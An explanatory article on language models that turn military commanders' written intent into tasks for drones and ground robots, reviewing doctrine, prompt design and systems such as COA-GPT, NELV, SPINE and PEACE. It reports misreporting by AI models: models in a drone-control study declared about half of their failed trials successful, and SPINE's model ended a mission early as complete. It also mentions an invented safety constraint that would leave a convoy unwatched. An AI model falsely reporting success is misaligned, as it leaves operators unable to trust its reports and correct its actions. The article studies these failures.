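# Language models that turn a commander's intent into tasks for drones and ground robots

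## Commander's intent and the job given to a language model

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no one aboard. Operators have mostly directed these vehicles with joysticks, menus and points marked on a map. Since 2023, researchers and armed forces have tried using large language models instead. An officer writes or speaks an order in ordinary language, much as they would to a human subordinate, and the model interprets it and assigns tasks to the vehicles. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) has offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that can do this.

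The difficulty is that military orders leave a great deal out, and officers learn to write them that way.

### What commander's intent contains

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, meaning how things should stand when it ends. It can also include key tasks. According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), it should let subordinates act toward the commander's aims without further orders, even when the plan no longer works.

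The purpose goes beyond the reason for the immediate job and connects the unit's operation to what the next commander up is trying to achieve. For example, a company might hold a hill to keep a supply route open behind it. A company commander who knows this can make sensible choices if the hill turns out to be a poor position. Key tasks are the significant things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of terrain. They don't belong to any single unit, though a unit may have to derive its own tasks from them. The end state describes where the commander wants friendly forces to be when the operation ends, and the desired condition of the enemy, the terrain and the civilians on it.

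All of this should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

In *Command and Control*, the U.S. Marine Corps divides a mission more simply, into a task and the reason for it. The reason ranks higher because events can make the task obsolete while the reason still holds.

A short order relies on the subordinate to infer what it leaves out, as a historical case in the Army's manual shows. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he should break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage the resources there. Grant declined to give him a plan of campaign but asked to see Sherman's own. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant did not ask for this in the passages of his letter that the manual reprints. Sherman inferred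 it from the overall campaign, in which all the armies were to move together.

### Why orders are short

Part of the explanation is that plans become outdated. The enemy does something unexpected, a route becomes impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies, and the person on the spot usually sees it first. If the order prescribed the means in detail, that person's instructions no longer fit the situation. In its 1905 field regulations, the Army already warned against detailed instructions where the situation might change before an order arrived.

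Long orders also take time to send by radio, and every clarification means another transmission. The Marine Corps argues that people with shared experience and a common outlook can coordinate while transmitting very little information, which leaves the organization less exposed when communications fail. The Marine Corps Association says in *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* that commanders need more skill in stating their intent clearly when their units are more likely to lose contact. Transmissions can also give away a position. In its recent doctrine note on command posts, presented in a video by DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Army tells leaders to disperse their headquarters into small nodes and manage the signatures an enemy could use to find them.

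Orders also leave things out because the Army tells officers that a mission order should never repeat what is already in standard operating procedures or what the force commonly understands. A gap in an order therefore often marks a place where the commander expects the reader to know the answer already. This is the most awkward reason for a language model, which receives the same text with the same gaps.

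Both services limit who gets this latitude. The Army bases the level of control on factors such as training, trust, shared understanding and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity, and it wants tighter control for operations that need close timing, such as air assaults. The Marine Corps advises more direction for less mature subordinates. Read literally, that guidance suggests that newly fielded software should get long, explicit orders, but much of the appeal of language models is the hope that they can work without such orders from the start.

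### What a human subordinate adds

A lieutenant reading a two-sentence order has attended the same schools as the captain who wrote it. They share a doctrine and a professional vocabulary, which the Army says let even hastily assembled units work together. They have probably trained together too. The Marine Corps compares the resulting teamwork to that of a basketball team or an improvising jazz band, and stresses that it comes only from repeated practice. The lieutenant also knows what this captain worries about and what the captain means by "soon".

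The lieutenant can also ask questions. The Army prefers commanders to deliver their intent face to face because a subordinate can then clear up a doubtful point at once, or restate the order in a backbrief so that the commander can correct it.

A language model given the same order has only some of this. Vocabulary is probably the smallest gap, because both services publish their doctrine and models learn from text of that kind. But the model has never exercised with the unit, and it has the unit's standing procedures and the commander's habits only if someone has put them into its input. Its information about the ground is limited to the map data and sensor reports that other software passes to it. It can send the commander a question only if its designers built a way to do so and the radio link is up. Nor can anyone hold it to account for a bad guess. Army commanders may delegate authority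 but never responsibility, so the human who gave the order remains responsible if the model misreads it.

### Language models, planners and controllers

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, called a prompt, it produces a continuation one fragment at a time, and further training makes that continuation a useful response to an instruction. What it contains about convoys or bridges comes from regularities in what people have written, not from rules that developers wrote into it: that convoys mostly use roads, that 1800 is six in the evening, that one should be careful around a clinic. This is the "learned common sense" in question. Because the model is built to produce plausible text, it can make plausible mistakes. It is usable for robots because its output can be a structured command that other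 software carries out.

The language model usually serves as the planner, which chooses the sequence of tasks. Conventional software, called the controller, flies or drives the vehicle and steers it around obstacles during each task. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), a study of how developers use these models in drone projects, divides the work into four steps: information input, task planning, control execution and result feedback. In the input step, the model turns free text into a structured intent. A request to photograph a bridge from its west side, for instance, becomes an action, a location and a mission type. In some projects, the model also writes the low-level flight code.

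There are practical reasons to keep the language model at a higher level of the system. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), researchers connected 21 language models to simulated aircraft through a single interface, and six of them to real quadcopters (small drones with four rotors). They found that a model has no clock, so the code beneath it has to handle timing, which matters for any order with a deadline. The models also reported about half of the failed trials as successes, so an operator should get the mission's status from the part of the system that holds that information. Limits that the researchers set where the model could not change them held in every trial.

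Designs differ widely in how much of the planning the model does. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), the model only converts what a person says into one of a few structured requests (add a task, update an obstacle, change a priority). A conventional planner then decides which of two drones and two ground robots should act. When a new job comes in that only a ground robot can do, the planner takes a ground robot off a nearer task and sends it to the new one. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) makes the model the central commander of a group of ground vehicles, on the grounds that its built-in knowledge of the world lets it plan flexibly without a fixed procedure.

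When an order is short, a model acting as commander has to work out what the order leaves unsaid, whereas a model acting as translator relies on the human to have done most of the interpreting before speaking.

### The formats that came before

Earlier systems required people to write intent in a form that software could process. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes early command systems built on ontologies, which are catalogues of concepts, each matched to one algorithm the robots could run. These systems needed extensive manual design and could not handle ambiguous intent. Other researchers translated instructions into formal specifications, which define missions in a language with exact semantics.

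Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, came closest to commander's intent as soldiers use the term. They represented intent as goals and constraints, and tried to extract them from ordinary writing because structured interfaces for entering them get complicated and people give up on them. They had 230 people place troops on a map from the board game Risk, score six fixed goals from −100 to 100, choose up to eight constraints, and describe their strategy in their own words, which produced 1,053 examples. A small language model trained on these examples recovered the goals and constraints better than both the average human interpreter and the version of ChatGPT available at the time.

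People are a weaker benchmark than one might assume, at least when they have only the text to go on. But the model also had the advantage of a closed list of six goals and 190 possible constraints, drawn up beforehand, which no officer could supply for a real road.

Language models seem to offer a way around the list. The central question is whether learned common sense can replace hand-built representations of intent. This is harder than it looks because the old formats did two jobs. They conveyed the commander's intent to the machine, and they gave other software something exact to check a plan against. A model could become very good at the first job without doing the second. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* describes a similar trade-off between leaving planning to a general model and coding every use case as a separate skill, which is safer by construction but much more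 work.

### An example order

The following order is constructed, for illustration only. A commander has two quadcopters and one ground robot. The map shows a road, a bridge, a village and a clinic. The commander sends:

> Watch the north road so the convoy can reach the bridge by 1800. Keep radio traffic low.

| Part of the order | What it states | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
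| "Watch the north road" | Observe one named road | Start before the convoy gets there; keep up the watch when a battery runs down; report threats and obstructions | Which stretch; which vehicle goes where; what is worth reporting |
| "so the convoy can reach the bridge" | The purpose of watching | The convoy will use this road; the vehicles must stay out of its way | Whether to keep watching while it crosses; what to do if the road is blocked |
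| "by 1800" | The convoy's deadline | A warning has to arrive early enough to act on | When the convoy sets out and how fast it moves |
| "Keep radio traffic low" | A limit on transmissions | Short reports and no continuous video | How low; whether an urgent warning overrides the limit |
| Village and clinic (on the map only) | Nothing | Do not endanger the people there | Whether the drones may fly over either place |

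In doctrinal terms, the order has a purpose, one key task and a minimal end state. The commander wants the convoy at the bridge by 1800 but has not described the condition of anything else.

Some of the entries under "implies" are less certain than they look. The sentence fits two situations equally well. In one, which most readers will assume, the convoy travels on the north road. In the other, the convoy arrives from the south and any trouble would come by the north road. The commander knows which is correct, and so would a lieutenant who had seen the convoy's route. The two readings put the quadcopters in different places, facing different ways.

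A simpler mistake is to misread the deadline. The convoy should be at the bridge at 1800, so a plan that starts the watch at that time uses the right number but does not fulfil the mission.

The second sentence is in tension with the first, since watching is useless unless the vehicles report what they see. "Low" radio traffic therefore cannot sensibly mean "none", and a warning that the road is blocked is presumably worth sending. Whether to ask if the drones may fly over the village is harder to judge, because asking adds to the radio traffic the commander wanted to limit, but guessing might be worse.

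Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road at 1700. The vehicles could still carry out their task by watching the impassable road until dark, but a different response would serve the purpose better, perhaps sending a short report immediately and a quadcopter to look for a way around. The order doesn't explicitly authorize either action, but a competent subordinate would at least send the report.

The clinic is the hardest case. The order never mentions it, yet most commanders would be angry if the ground robot parked across its entrance. Keeping the entrance clear is an unstated constraint, a limit the commander would want respected but did not state. It is also easy to invent a constraint that neither the order, its context nor any applicable rule calls for, such as a ban on all flight within a kilometer of the clinic. If the north road runs past the clinic, that ban would leave the convoy unwatched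 along that stretch.

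## How a written order becomes a list of tasks

Software first places the commander's order in a much longer prompt that also describes the vehicles, the terrain and the available actions. The model returns a plan in an agreed format, and more software turns it into commands for the controllers.

### What goes into the prompt

A typical prompt first gives the model a role, such as assistant to a military commander, then describes the terrain, the situation and the vehicles. In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) recommended describing the surroundings, the robot's current state, the goal and any constraints, and including a few solved examples. They also listed the functions the robot could carry out. This list is the action library, the fixed set of behaviors a planner may call. Each function needs a descriptive name and an explanation of the values it takes,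 because ChatGPT made values up when the explanation lacked detail.

In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) measured how much different kinds of information in the prompt contribute. Their system turns a request of 70 to 102 words into a complete program for one drone. They tried five missions, including package delivery, cable inspection and a search for a person in a hazard vest, and generated five programs for each. The prompt always included coding guidelines, flight limits, function descriptions and examples. They added facts about the drone (speed, battery, sensors), the computing available (which image-analysis models could run, and where) and the surroundings (obstacles, flight corridors, altitude limits).

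| Information added to the fixed instructions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Drone and surroundings | 24% |
| Drone and computing | 60% |
| Computing and surroundings | 80% |
| All three | 100% |

With 25 runs per row, the difference between 60% and 80% could be chance, but the difference between 8% and 100% is too large to be. All five missions failed when Astu and Simmhan removed the examples. The delivery programs could not reliably avoid obstacles without a description of the surroundings. The radio-tower inspection went worse without the drone's details, because a sensible search pattern depends on how much the camera covers from a given height.

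A model cannot learn from its training the battery life of a particular drone or the position of a particular tower, so somebody has to write such facts down in a structured form and keep them current. Language models may spare the commander from filling in a formal description of intent, but AeroGen still needed structured descriptions of nearly everything else. Keeping those descriptions current is manageable for a campus field but much harder for a road that an enemy can mine overnight.

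### From text to commands

The model outputs text, often in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. A program called a parser reads this text and matches each action to the software that carries it out. In the design that Vemprala and colleagues describe, a function call to move to a point can start a motion planner that avoids obstacles and sends low-level commands to the motors. Engineers can then switch to a different drone by changing the software that runs when the function is called, without changing the function name the language model uses.

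A parser can also reject a call with an unknown name or a missing value before any drone or robot moves, and some systems send the rejected call back to the model to try again.

The format can include questions and reasons as well as commands. If it has no place for questions, the model has to guess what an ambiguous instruction means. Vemprala and colleagues had ChatGPT label each part of its answer as a question, a command or a reason. With two couches in the room, it responded to an instruction by asking which one the user meant.

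### Three forms of output

Current designs go back to robotics research from 2022 and 2023. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short label. For every skill, a language model estimated how likely its label was to be the next step in the instruction, and separately trained software estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities, carried out the highest-scoring skill and repeated the process until the top choice was "done". In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74%. It struggled with negation, such as a request for a snack that wasn't an apple, and often stopped too early on long tasks. Later that year, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described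 a system in which a model wrote short programs instead of choosing from a list. Vemprala and colleagues then used ChatGPT to write code for several kinds of robot, including drones, with a person checking the code before it ran.

The simplest output today is a list of calls to the action library. The model fills in which vehicle should do what, where and when. Software can easily check such a list by comparing every name and number with what exists. A model that writes its calls freely can still propose a skill that the robot lacks. SayCan ruled this out by having its model only score existing skills.

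A plan written as a plain list of actions from a library is rigid. If the library has no "follow" action, the model has to approximate it with a series of "go to" calls or leave it out. A plain list also has no conditions, so if a tree falls across the road after the model has written the list, the vehicles carry on with tasks that no longer make sense.

Generated code is more flexible, because a program can contain conditions, loops and arithmetic. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the code moved a robot right until it detected an apple. When asked for something similar "but faster", the model turned the vague word into a number by doubling the speed. They also tested a simulated robot arm on instructions that did not appear in the prompt. The arm completed 80% of the multi-step tasks using generated code, against 64% using a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary sentences. On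 tasks that needed exact placement, such as laying blocks in a diagonal line, it completed 62% using code, while the sentence-writing planner could not be used for them.

Programs can fail in more ways than lists. Some don't run, and others run but do the wrong thing, like the failed programs Astu and Simmhan examined, which misread waypoints, pointed the drone the wrong way, chose the wrong analysis tool or broke flight rules. With little guidance in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working programs for only 35% of the researchers' navigation tasks and for none of the five missions that also needed image analysis or other services. A program can also get stuck in a loop, as when the robot that moves right until it sees an apple keeps going because there is no apple.

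Before running a program, Liang and colleagues checked it for import statements and a few other risky features of Python, and they gave it access only to approved functions. These precautions help protect the computer, but they don't show that a flight path is sensible. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, identifies the link to the physical world as the central bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's motion is continuous and partly random. One compromise is to restrict the form of the generated program. For example, Code-BT, a system described in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), converts programs into behavior trees, a more constrained kind of robot controller.

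Even good code can depend on something the model assumed. Vemprala and colleagues present a program for making an omelette as an example of good prompting. In it, the robot goes to the fridge and picks up eggs, although the prompt's list of objects didn't include eggs. Most cooks would also assume that the fridge contains eggs, but the program works only if it does.

The remaining option is for the model to issue tool calls one at a time. It requests an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt before the next call. This suits orders in which the next step depends on what a drone finds. It is slower, because every step needs another run of the model, and it depends on the model reading the results correctly. The false reports of success in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* suggest that models can't be relied on to do that.

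*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls with generated code on 14 models, using ordinary software functions rather than robots. Code matched or beat tool calls for 11 of the models. Three older OpenAI models did much worse with code because they wrote the symbols for a line break where the program needed an actual new line, which crashed their longer programs. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 81.9% with tool calls to 55% with code. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing tool calls altogether when a task needed slightly more than 70 at once, while its programs still covered all 100 calls in the largest test. A commander with three vehicles is unlikely to need more than 70 calls at once.

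Code was ahead by 18.8 percentage points on chains of 12 or more calls, where each call needed the result of the one before. This advantage probably won't carry over to drones, because to write the whole chain as one program, the models had to work out the intermediate results in advance from their own knowledge. They can do this for a calculation, but not for something that has to be observed, such as whether a tree has fallen across a road.

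### COA-GPT: a battle plan as a list of calls

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, applied the list format to a military problem in *COA-GPT*. "COA" stands for course of action, the Army's term for a candidate plan.

The test took place in a modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II. In the scenario, Operation TigerClaw, a US task force must cross a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The task force has nine armor units, three mechanized infantry units, two aviation units, one mortar unit and one reconnaissance unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy's 17 units, which defend fixed positions at the crossings, except for one aviation unit that flies a set patrol.

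The model was GPT-4 Turbo, or GPT-4 Vision in the runs that added a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant and gave it the mission and the coordinates of four bridges. Each unit on either side had a JSON entry with its identification number, type, allegiance and position. The doctrine consisted of a few sentences naming the forms of maneuver and the main offensive and defensive tasks.

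The action library had two movement commands. One sent a unit to a point and had it fight any enemy it met on the way. The other sent it to attack a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit had to receive one. The model returned a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and the list of commands. Software then converted the commands into the game's own function calls.

The sample answer in the prompt broke the prompt's rules. It used a plain "move" command that was not in the library, and its attack command left out the target's coordinates. The simulations evidently ran anyway, but a model that copied the sample faithfully would have produced calls the library did not define.

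Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with four versions of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error over many simulated battles. They also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. For each version of COA-GPT they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. A side earned 10 points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for every one of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

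Without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all four learning systems. The version with the image did about as well as those systems, and outscored them after feedback. The best version scored 3.4% below the human expert, whose results varied more. COA-GPT also produced a plan within seconds and could handle a new map or a different set of forces without retraining. The strongest learning system needed 112,000 simulated battles to train.

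However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. The human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because each unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end. The learning systems and the human could adjust throughout the battle.

They also conclude that the plans were aligned with the commander's intent, but the game scores and casualties they measured cannot show whether that is true. The order was to seize an objective, yet the scoring rules they describe award no points for seizing it. A force could cross the bridges, destroy the defenders, stop short of the objective and still score well.

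The human feedback has a similar problem. It consisted of the same two sentences for every plan. The first was an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scout to a particular bridge, split most of the remaining force into two groups and direct them at the enemy artillery, and it included the command to use. A commander who relies on intent would leave such detailed tasks to subordinates. The higher scores show that GPT-4 could follow specific tactical advice and that the advice was good.

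The original order also left little to infer, since it came with coordinates and a list of every enemy unit. Both commands lead to combat, so the system had no direct way to express an order such as "watch the north road".

### NELV: the model only reads the order

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, gave the model a much smaller job. In their system, NELV, the model fills in a short form and conventional software does the rest. They chose this design because they judged that general-purpose models were not yet capable enough to plan routes and flight paths.

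In the paper's patrol example, a pilot asks to check all forests within 5 km of Purdue University. The model returns four values: the starting point, the target ("forests"), the range in meters and the number of aircraft. The pilot hasn't said how many aircraft to use, so the model enters the default of one. When the pilot adds that five aircraft are available, the model updates that value and keeps the others.

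A map service then finds the forests, and a route planner divides them into five routes. On longer missions, a path planner adds waypoints that avoid restricted airspace and weighs distance against weather and the risk to people below. The control software adds takeoff and landing patterns, and a safety pilot monitors the flight. The pilot can inspect and change the result at every stage.

Systems commonly divide this work between a language model and specialized software. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns mission text into tasks, then into assignments, paths, a schedule and execution. The language model can interpret the request and choose tools, but specialized software must guarantee that the plan is physically possible. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* surveyed 52 developers, and 82.7% preferred to have the model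 assist on board rather than control the aircraft directly.

NELV's main result is a "mission success" rate above 97% over 2,000 pairs of airports. This rate counts flight plans that met all the constraints, not actual flights, and every failure came from the path planner. The result is therefore very little evidence of how well the language model understood its instructions.

Yuan and colleagues tested value extraction separately, using public dialogues about everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings rather than drone orders. They compared eight fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The best one extracted 86.5% of the values correctly, roughly twice the rate of the best method without a language model. Because 99.9% of its answers were valid JSON, checking the format would have caught almost none of the wrong or missing values. Larger models would probably do better,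 but an officer's shorthand may be harder to interpret than these dialogues.

A more basic limit is that the form has no field for the purpose of an order. If a pilot writes that a flight is an urgent delivery of medicine, the urgency never reaches the route planner because NELV has no field for it. Similarly, the pilot has to remove airports with snowstorms by hand. The fixed form makes the model's output easy to check, but it is a very small, hand-built representation of intent.

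### The example order as tasks

For the example order, NELV's patrol form would record the north road as the target and three as the number of vehicles, if the model counts the ground robot. The form would leave out the convoy, the deadline and the limit on radio traffic.

A larger action library can express more of the order. Suppose it contains four actions (go to, observe, report and return), and the vehicle data in the prompt list 40 minutes of flying time over the road for each quadcopter. A model might then produce the tasks below. The last column is commentary that the vehicles would not receive.

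| Vehicle | Task | Time | Where the details come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter A | Observe the north road, then return | 1640–1720 | The order names the road; the times come from battery life, counted back from 1800 |
| Quadcopter B | Take over from A, then return | 1720–1800 | As above |
| Ground robot | Go to a spot beside the road near the bridge, clear of the clinic entrance, and observe | 1630–1800 | The order names the bridge; the map shows the clinic; keeping the entrance clear is an inference |
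| All three | Report only a threat or a blocked road | Throughout | An inference from the purpose and from "Keep radio traffic low" |

This is a reasonable plan, but without the last column all of its details look equally certain. The 1640 start time isn't based on the order and is just the earliest that two batteries allow. If the convoy sets out at 1600, the quadcopters miss the first 40 minutes of its drive. The table also leaves out the possibility that the convoy is coming from the south, so both the start time and the direction were settled in turning the order into tasks, without anyone deciding them.

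The output form also affects how well the plan handles changes. A fixed list would end the watch at 1800 even if the convoy is late. A program could keep quadcopter B over the road until the convoy reaches the bridge or the battery falls to a reserve level. Tool calls issued one at a time would cope best with a tree that falls at 1700, because the model would receive A's observation and could send B to look for a way around. But if the model runs at a ground station, every observation and new call has to travel over the radio, and the commander asked to keep radio traffic low.

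## Checking the plan and replanning when it fails

A model can write a bad plan, or events can spoil a sound one, as when a tree falls across a road the vehicles were going to use. Designers catch bad plans with a validator, software that checks a proposed plan against set rules before any vehicle moves. They handle later problems by replanning, in which the model writes a new plan after a failure or when new information arrives.

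### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a plan succeeds 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the mission. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, a 20-step plan succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and an eight-step plan with probability of about 85%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reversed this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how many steps a plan can have before its chance of success falls to a chosen level. If p is the reliability of each step and s is the chosen level, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of success falls to 50% at about 34 steps when each step is 98% reliable, and at about 69 steps when each is 99% reliable. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a plan can have for the same chance of success.

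The formula is only a guide. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and gave them the plan at every turn, so the models only had to carry it out. Errors still became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes once their input contained their own earlier ones. For models like that, 67% would be too optimistic. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 in that mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. But a drone's step can also fail because of wind, a weak battery or an outdated map, and better reasoning prevents few of those failures.

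Correcting errors makes the 20-step plan much more likely to succeed. It succeeds about 82% of the time if a checker catches half of the errors and a second try fixes them, and 96% of the time if the checker catches nine in ten.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. For each move, the software sampled answers from a language model until one answer led all the others by a set number of votes. The system finished without a mistake. By their formula, if a model is right 98% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in 118,000 moves.

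Voting corrects random errors, but it can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, for example because its map shows a bridge that a flood has washed away. The puzzle's rules never change and the software always knows where the disks are, whereas a robot has to go down a road to find out what is there.

### SPINE: plan, check, take one step

In *SPINE*, Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) run a loop of checking and replanning on an outdoor ground robot. Their planner, also called SPINE, accepts orders that leave out most of the task. For example, it had to infer from "Communications are down, why?" that the robot should inspect the radio towers.

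SPINE's map is a network of places and objects. A link between two places means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a place means that the robot can see the object from there. The map starts from satellite pictures, a drone survey or an earlier mission, so it has gaps and errors, and the robot's sensors correct it along the way. The language model receives all of this as text. In slightly simplified notation, each round of planning looks like this:

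    π_g(S, M, a, f) → a′
    π_v(a′, M) → (a″, f)

S is the mission specification, or the user's order. M is the current map, a is the list of actions the robot has already taken, and f is the feedback so far. The language model is the plan generator, π_g, which turns these four inputs into candidate actions, a′. The validator, π_v, compares the candidates with the map and returns the actions that pass, a″, along with any feedback. If nothing passes, the model tries again with the error message added to its input. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the software reports that it has no plan and asks the user for a new order.

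The validator applies three types of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The action exists in the library and has the right kind of values | The model gets a message pointing out the misspelled name or wrong value |
| Reachable | The current map contains a path to the destination | The model gets a list of the unreachable places and a suggestion of where to explore instead |
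| Explorable | The robot can find a clear path toward a point outside the known map | The robot goes as far as it can, and the model learns why it stopped |

The validator checks syntax and reachability before the robot moves. It can't do this for exploration because the map doesn't yet cover the area. Instead, the software finds the nearest reachable point toward the goal, sends the robot there, and repeats this until the robot arrives or meets an obstacle.

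SPINE also uses receding-horizon replanning. The model writes a sequence of actions, but the robot carries out only the first one. The model then receives what the robot has discovered and plans again. A mistake in a later action does no harm if the model corrects it before the robot gets that far.

Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who writes, "I need to cross the river." The map shows the robot's current location and a path to a dock, but not the boat just past the dock. The model reasons that a boat would get the user across and that boats are often near docks. It sets the robot's object detector to look for boats and proposes surveying the dock, then replanning. The validator accepts this plan because the action exists and the map shows a path to the dock. The robot drives there, the detector finds the boat, and the software adds it to the map. In the next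 round, the model reports the boat to the user.

The order doesn't mention a dock or a boat. The model supplied both from general knowledge, and the validator needed no information about rivers. If the model had sent the robot straight to an imagined boat, the validator would have rejected the action because the map contained no boat. This is a sensible way to use learned common sense, because the robot checks the model's guess about where to look.

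### How SPINE performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested five missions of two to eight subtasks each. Three took place in a simulated rural area of more than 40,000 square meters, and two in a real office park about half that size. In one office park mission, the robot had to check whether recent construction had affected a supply route to a dock, and a newly built fence blocked the way. In the other, it had to help a high-flying drone respond to a chemical spill by searching places the drone couldn't see. The model had to work out that these were the inside of a building and the ground under the trees.

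The SPINE paper compares its system with two alternatives. In "Explicit Tasking", a user gave the planner step-by-step instructions. "LLM-as-planner" received only the short order, but it had a full map, which the robot first had to make by driving around.

| Setting | Planner | Success | Time | Distance | User interactions | Model queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | SPINE | 94.3% | 537 s | 312 m | 1 | 6.6 |
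| Simulation | LLM-as-planner | 100% | 1,245 s | 677 m | 1 | 1.7 |
| Simulation | Explicit Tasking | 100% | 523 s | 292 m | 4 | 8.6 |
| Outdoors | SPINE | 100% | 1,126 s | 224 m | 1 | 8.3 |
| Outdoors | LLM-as-planner | 100% | 3,701 s | 571 m | 1 | 1.4 |
| Outdoors | Explicit Tasking | 100% | 1,035 s | 202 m | 5 | 8.6 |

SPINE took 3% longer than Explicit Tasking in simulation and 9% longer outdoors, but it needed only one message from the user instead of four or five. For an officer with other things to do, that is worth the extra time. SPINE's large savings over LLM-as-planner come mostly from not having to map the whole area first, so they would be much smaller for a unit that already had a good map.

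The researchers ran each mission only one to three times, so the 100% result outdoors is encouraging but is weak evidence of reliability. A person also had to take control of the robot during the experiments, both with SPINE and with Explicit Tasking. The laser sensor could not detect anything closer than about a meter, so nearby obstacles vanished from the map and the robot tried to drive into them. A validator that checks plans against the map cannot catch this kind of error.

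To measure how much the validator contributed, the researchers ran the system with and without it on the same order, deleting random parts of the starting map, and averaged the results over four trials. The validator mattered more when more of the map was missing, because the model tended to invent paths between places and to propose exploring points the robot couldn't reach. This suggests that validators will be most useful on ground that has recently changed, such as a road after shelling.

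SPINE's failures in simulation all came from the mission about communications. The area had two radio towers. In some runs, the robot inspected one and found it damaged, and the model then declared the mission complete without inspecting the other. Ending a mission is an action in SPINE's library, and its only constraint is syntax, so the validator accepted the early ending because the final answer was properly written.

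### PEACE: a safety check outside the planner

SPINE calls its language model after every action, which takes time and needs a connection. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone system designed to call the model as rarely as possible. The model writes the complete mission in one pass as a list of tool calls. For example, if the instruction is to take off to 5 meters and then move forward 3 meters, the model returns a takeoff call and a forward call with those numbers. A separate program, the executor, then carries out the list in order. It goes back to the model only if a tool call fails, and only a limited number of times.

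A safety service separate from the language model checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. It enforces an altitude range and a geofence, a boundary on the map around the takeoff point. Both checks are simple geometry, so an engineer can test them without testing the language model, which should make certification easier.

Uysal and colleagues tried the system in simulation on 108 written requests, eight of them unsafe, ranging from simple takeoffs to missions with several parts. They report no success rates, because they wanted to find out how the system behaves and where it fails. It was most reliable when the numbers in a request could go straight into a tool call, as with a flight to given coordinates. It also broke geometric paths into waypoints correctly when the request stated the shape and size. Missions with several dependent parts were more fragile, since an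 unnoticed failure in one part could make the rest fail.

They describe three recurring failures. Sometimes the model wrote a plan that broke the required format or a mission rule, and the system either stopped or asked for another plan. Sometimes the camera software did not find the requested object or was unsure of its position, so searches shrank to almost nothing. Sometimes the safety service rejected an action that would have crossed the geofence or broken the altitude limit, so the mission failed.

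Those safety stops are intentional. If a user tells a drone to leave its permitted area, ending the flight is right. But the same rule can end a useful patrol because one waypoint lies two meters outside the boundary. In the example order, a drone that stopped for that reason at 1650 would leave the convoy unwatched, even though it had followed its safety rules.

The service is less strict about altitude. If a planned height is outside the permitted range, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value. The mission continues, but the drone no longer follows the original plan. For example, if a quadcopter needs to be at 100 meters to see over a ridge, flying at 60 meters is of little use.

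Planning in a single pass has another drawback, which Uysal and colleagues acknowledge. The model receives updated information about the world only when a tool call fails. If the object of a search moves after the model has written the plan, the drone can fly to the old position without any call failing, so nothing triggers a new plan.

### What sets off a new plan

Every replanning system depends on detecting that the old plan has failed. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* traced 28 of the models' 62 false reports of success to messages from the study's own software. In five cases, the software had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In the other 23, it had sent a true message that could be mistaken for a report of completion, most often the word "success", which meant only that the software had accepted a movement command, before the aircraft had moved. Clearer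 messages would probably have prevented many of these errors, but the remaining 34 false reports did not come from misleading messages.

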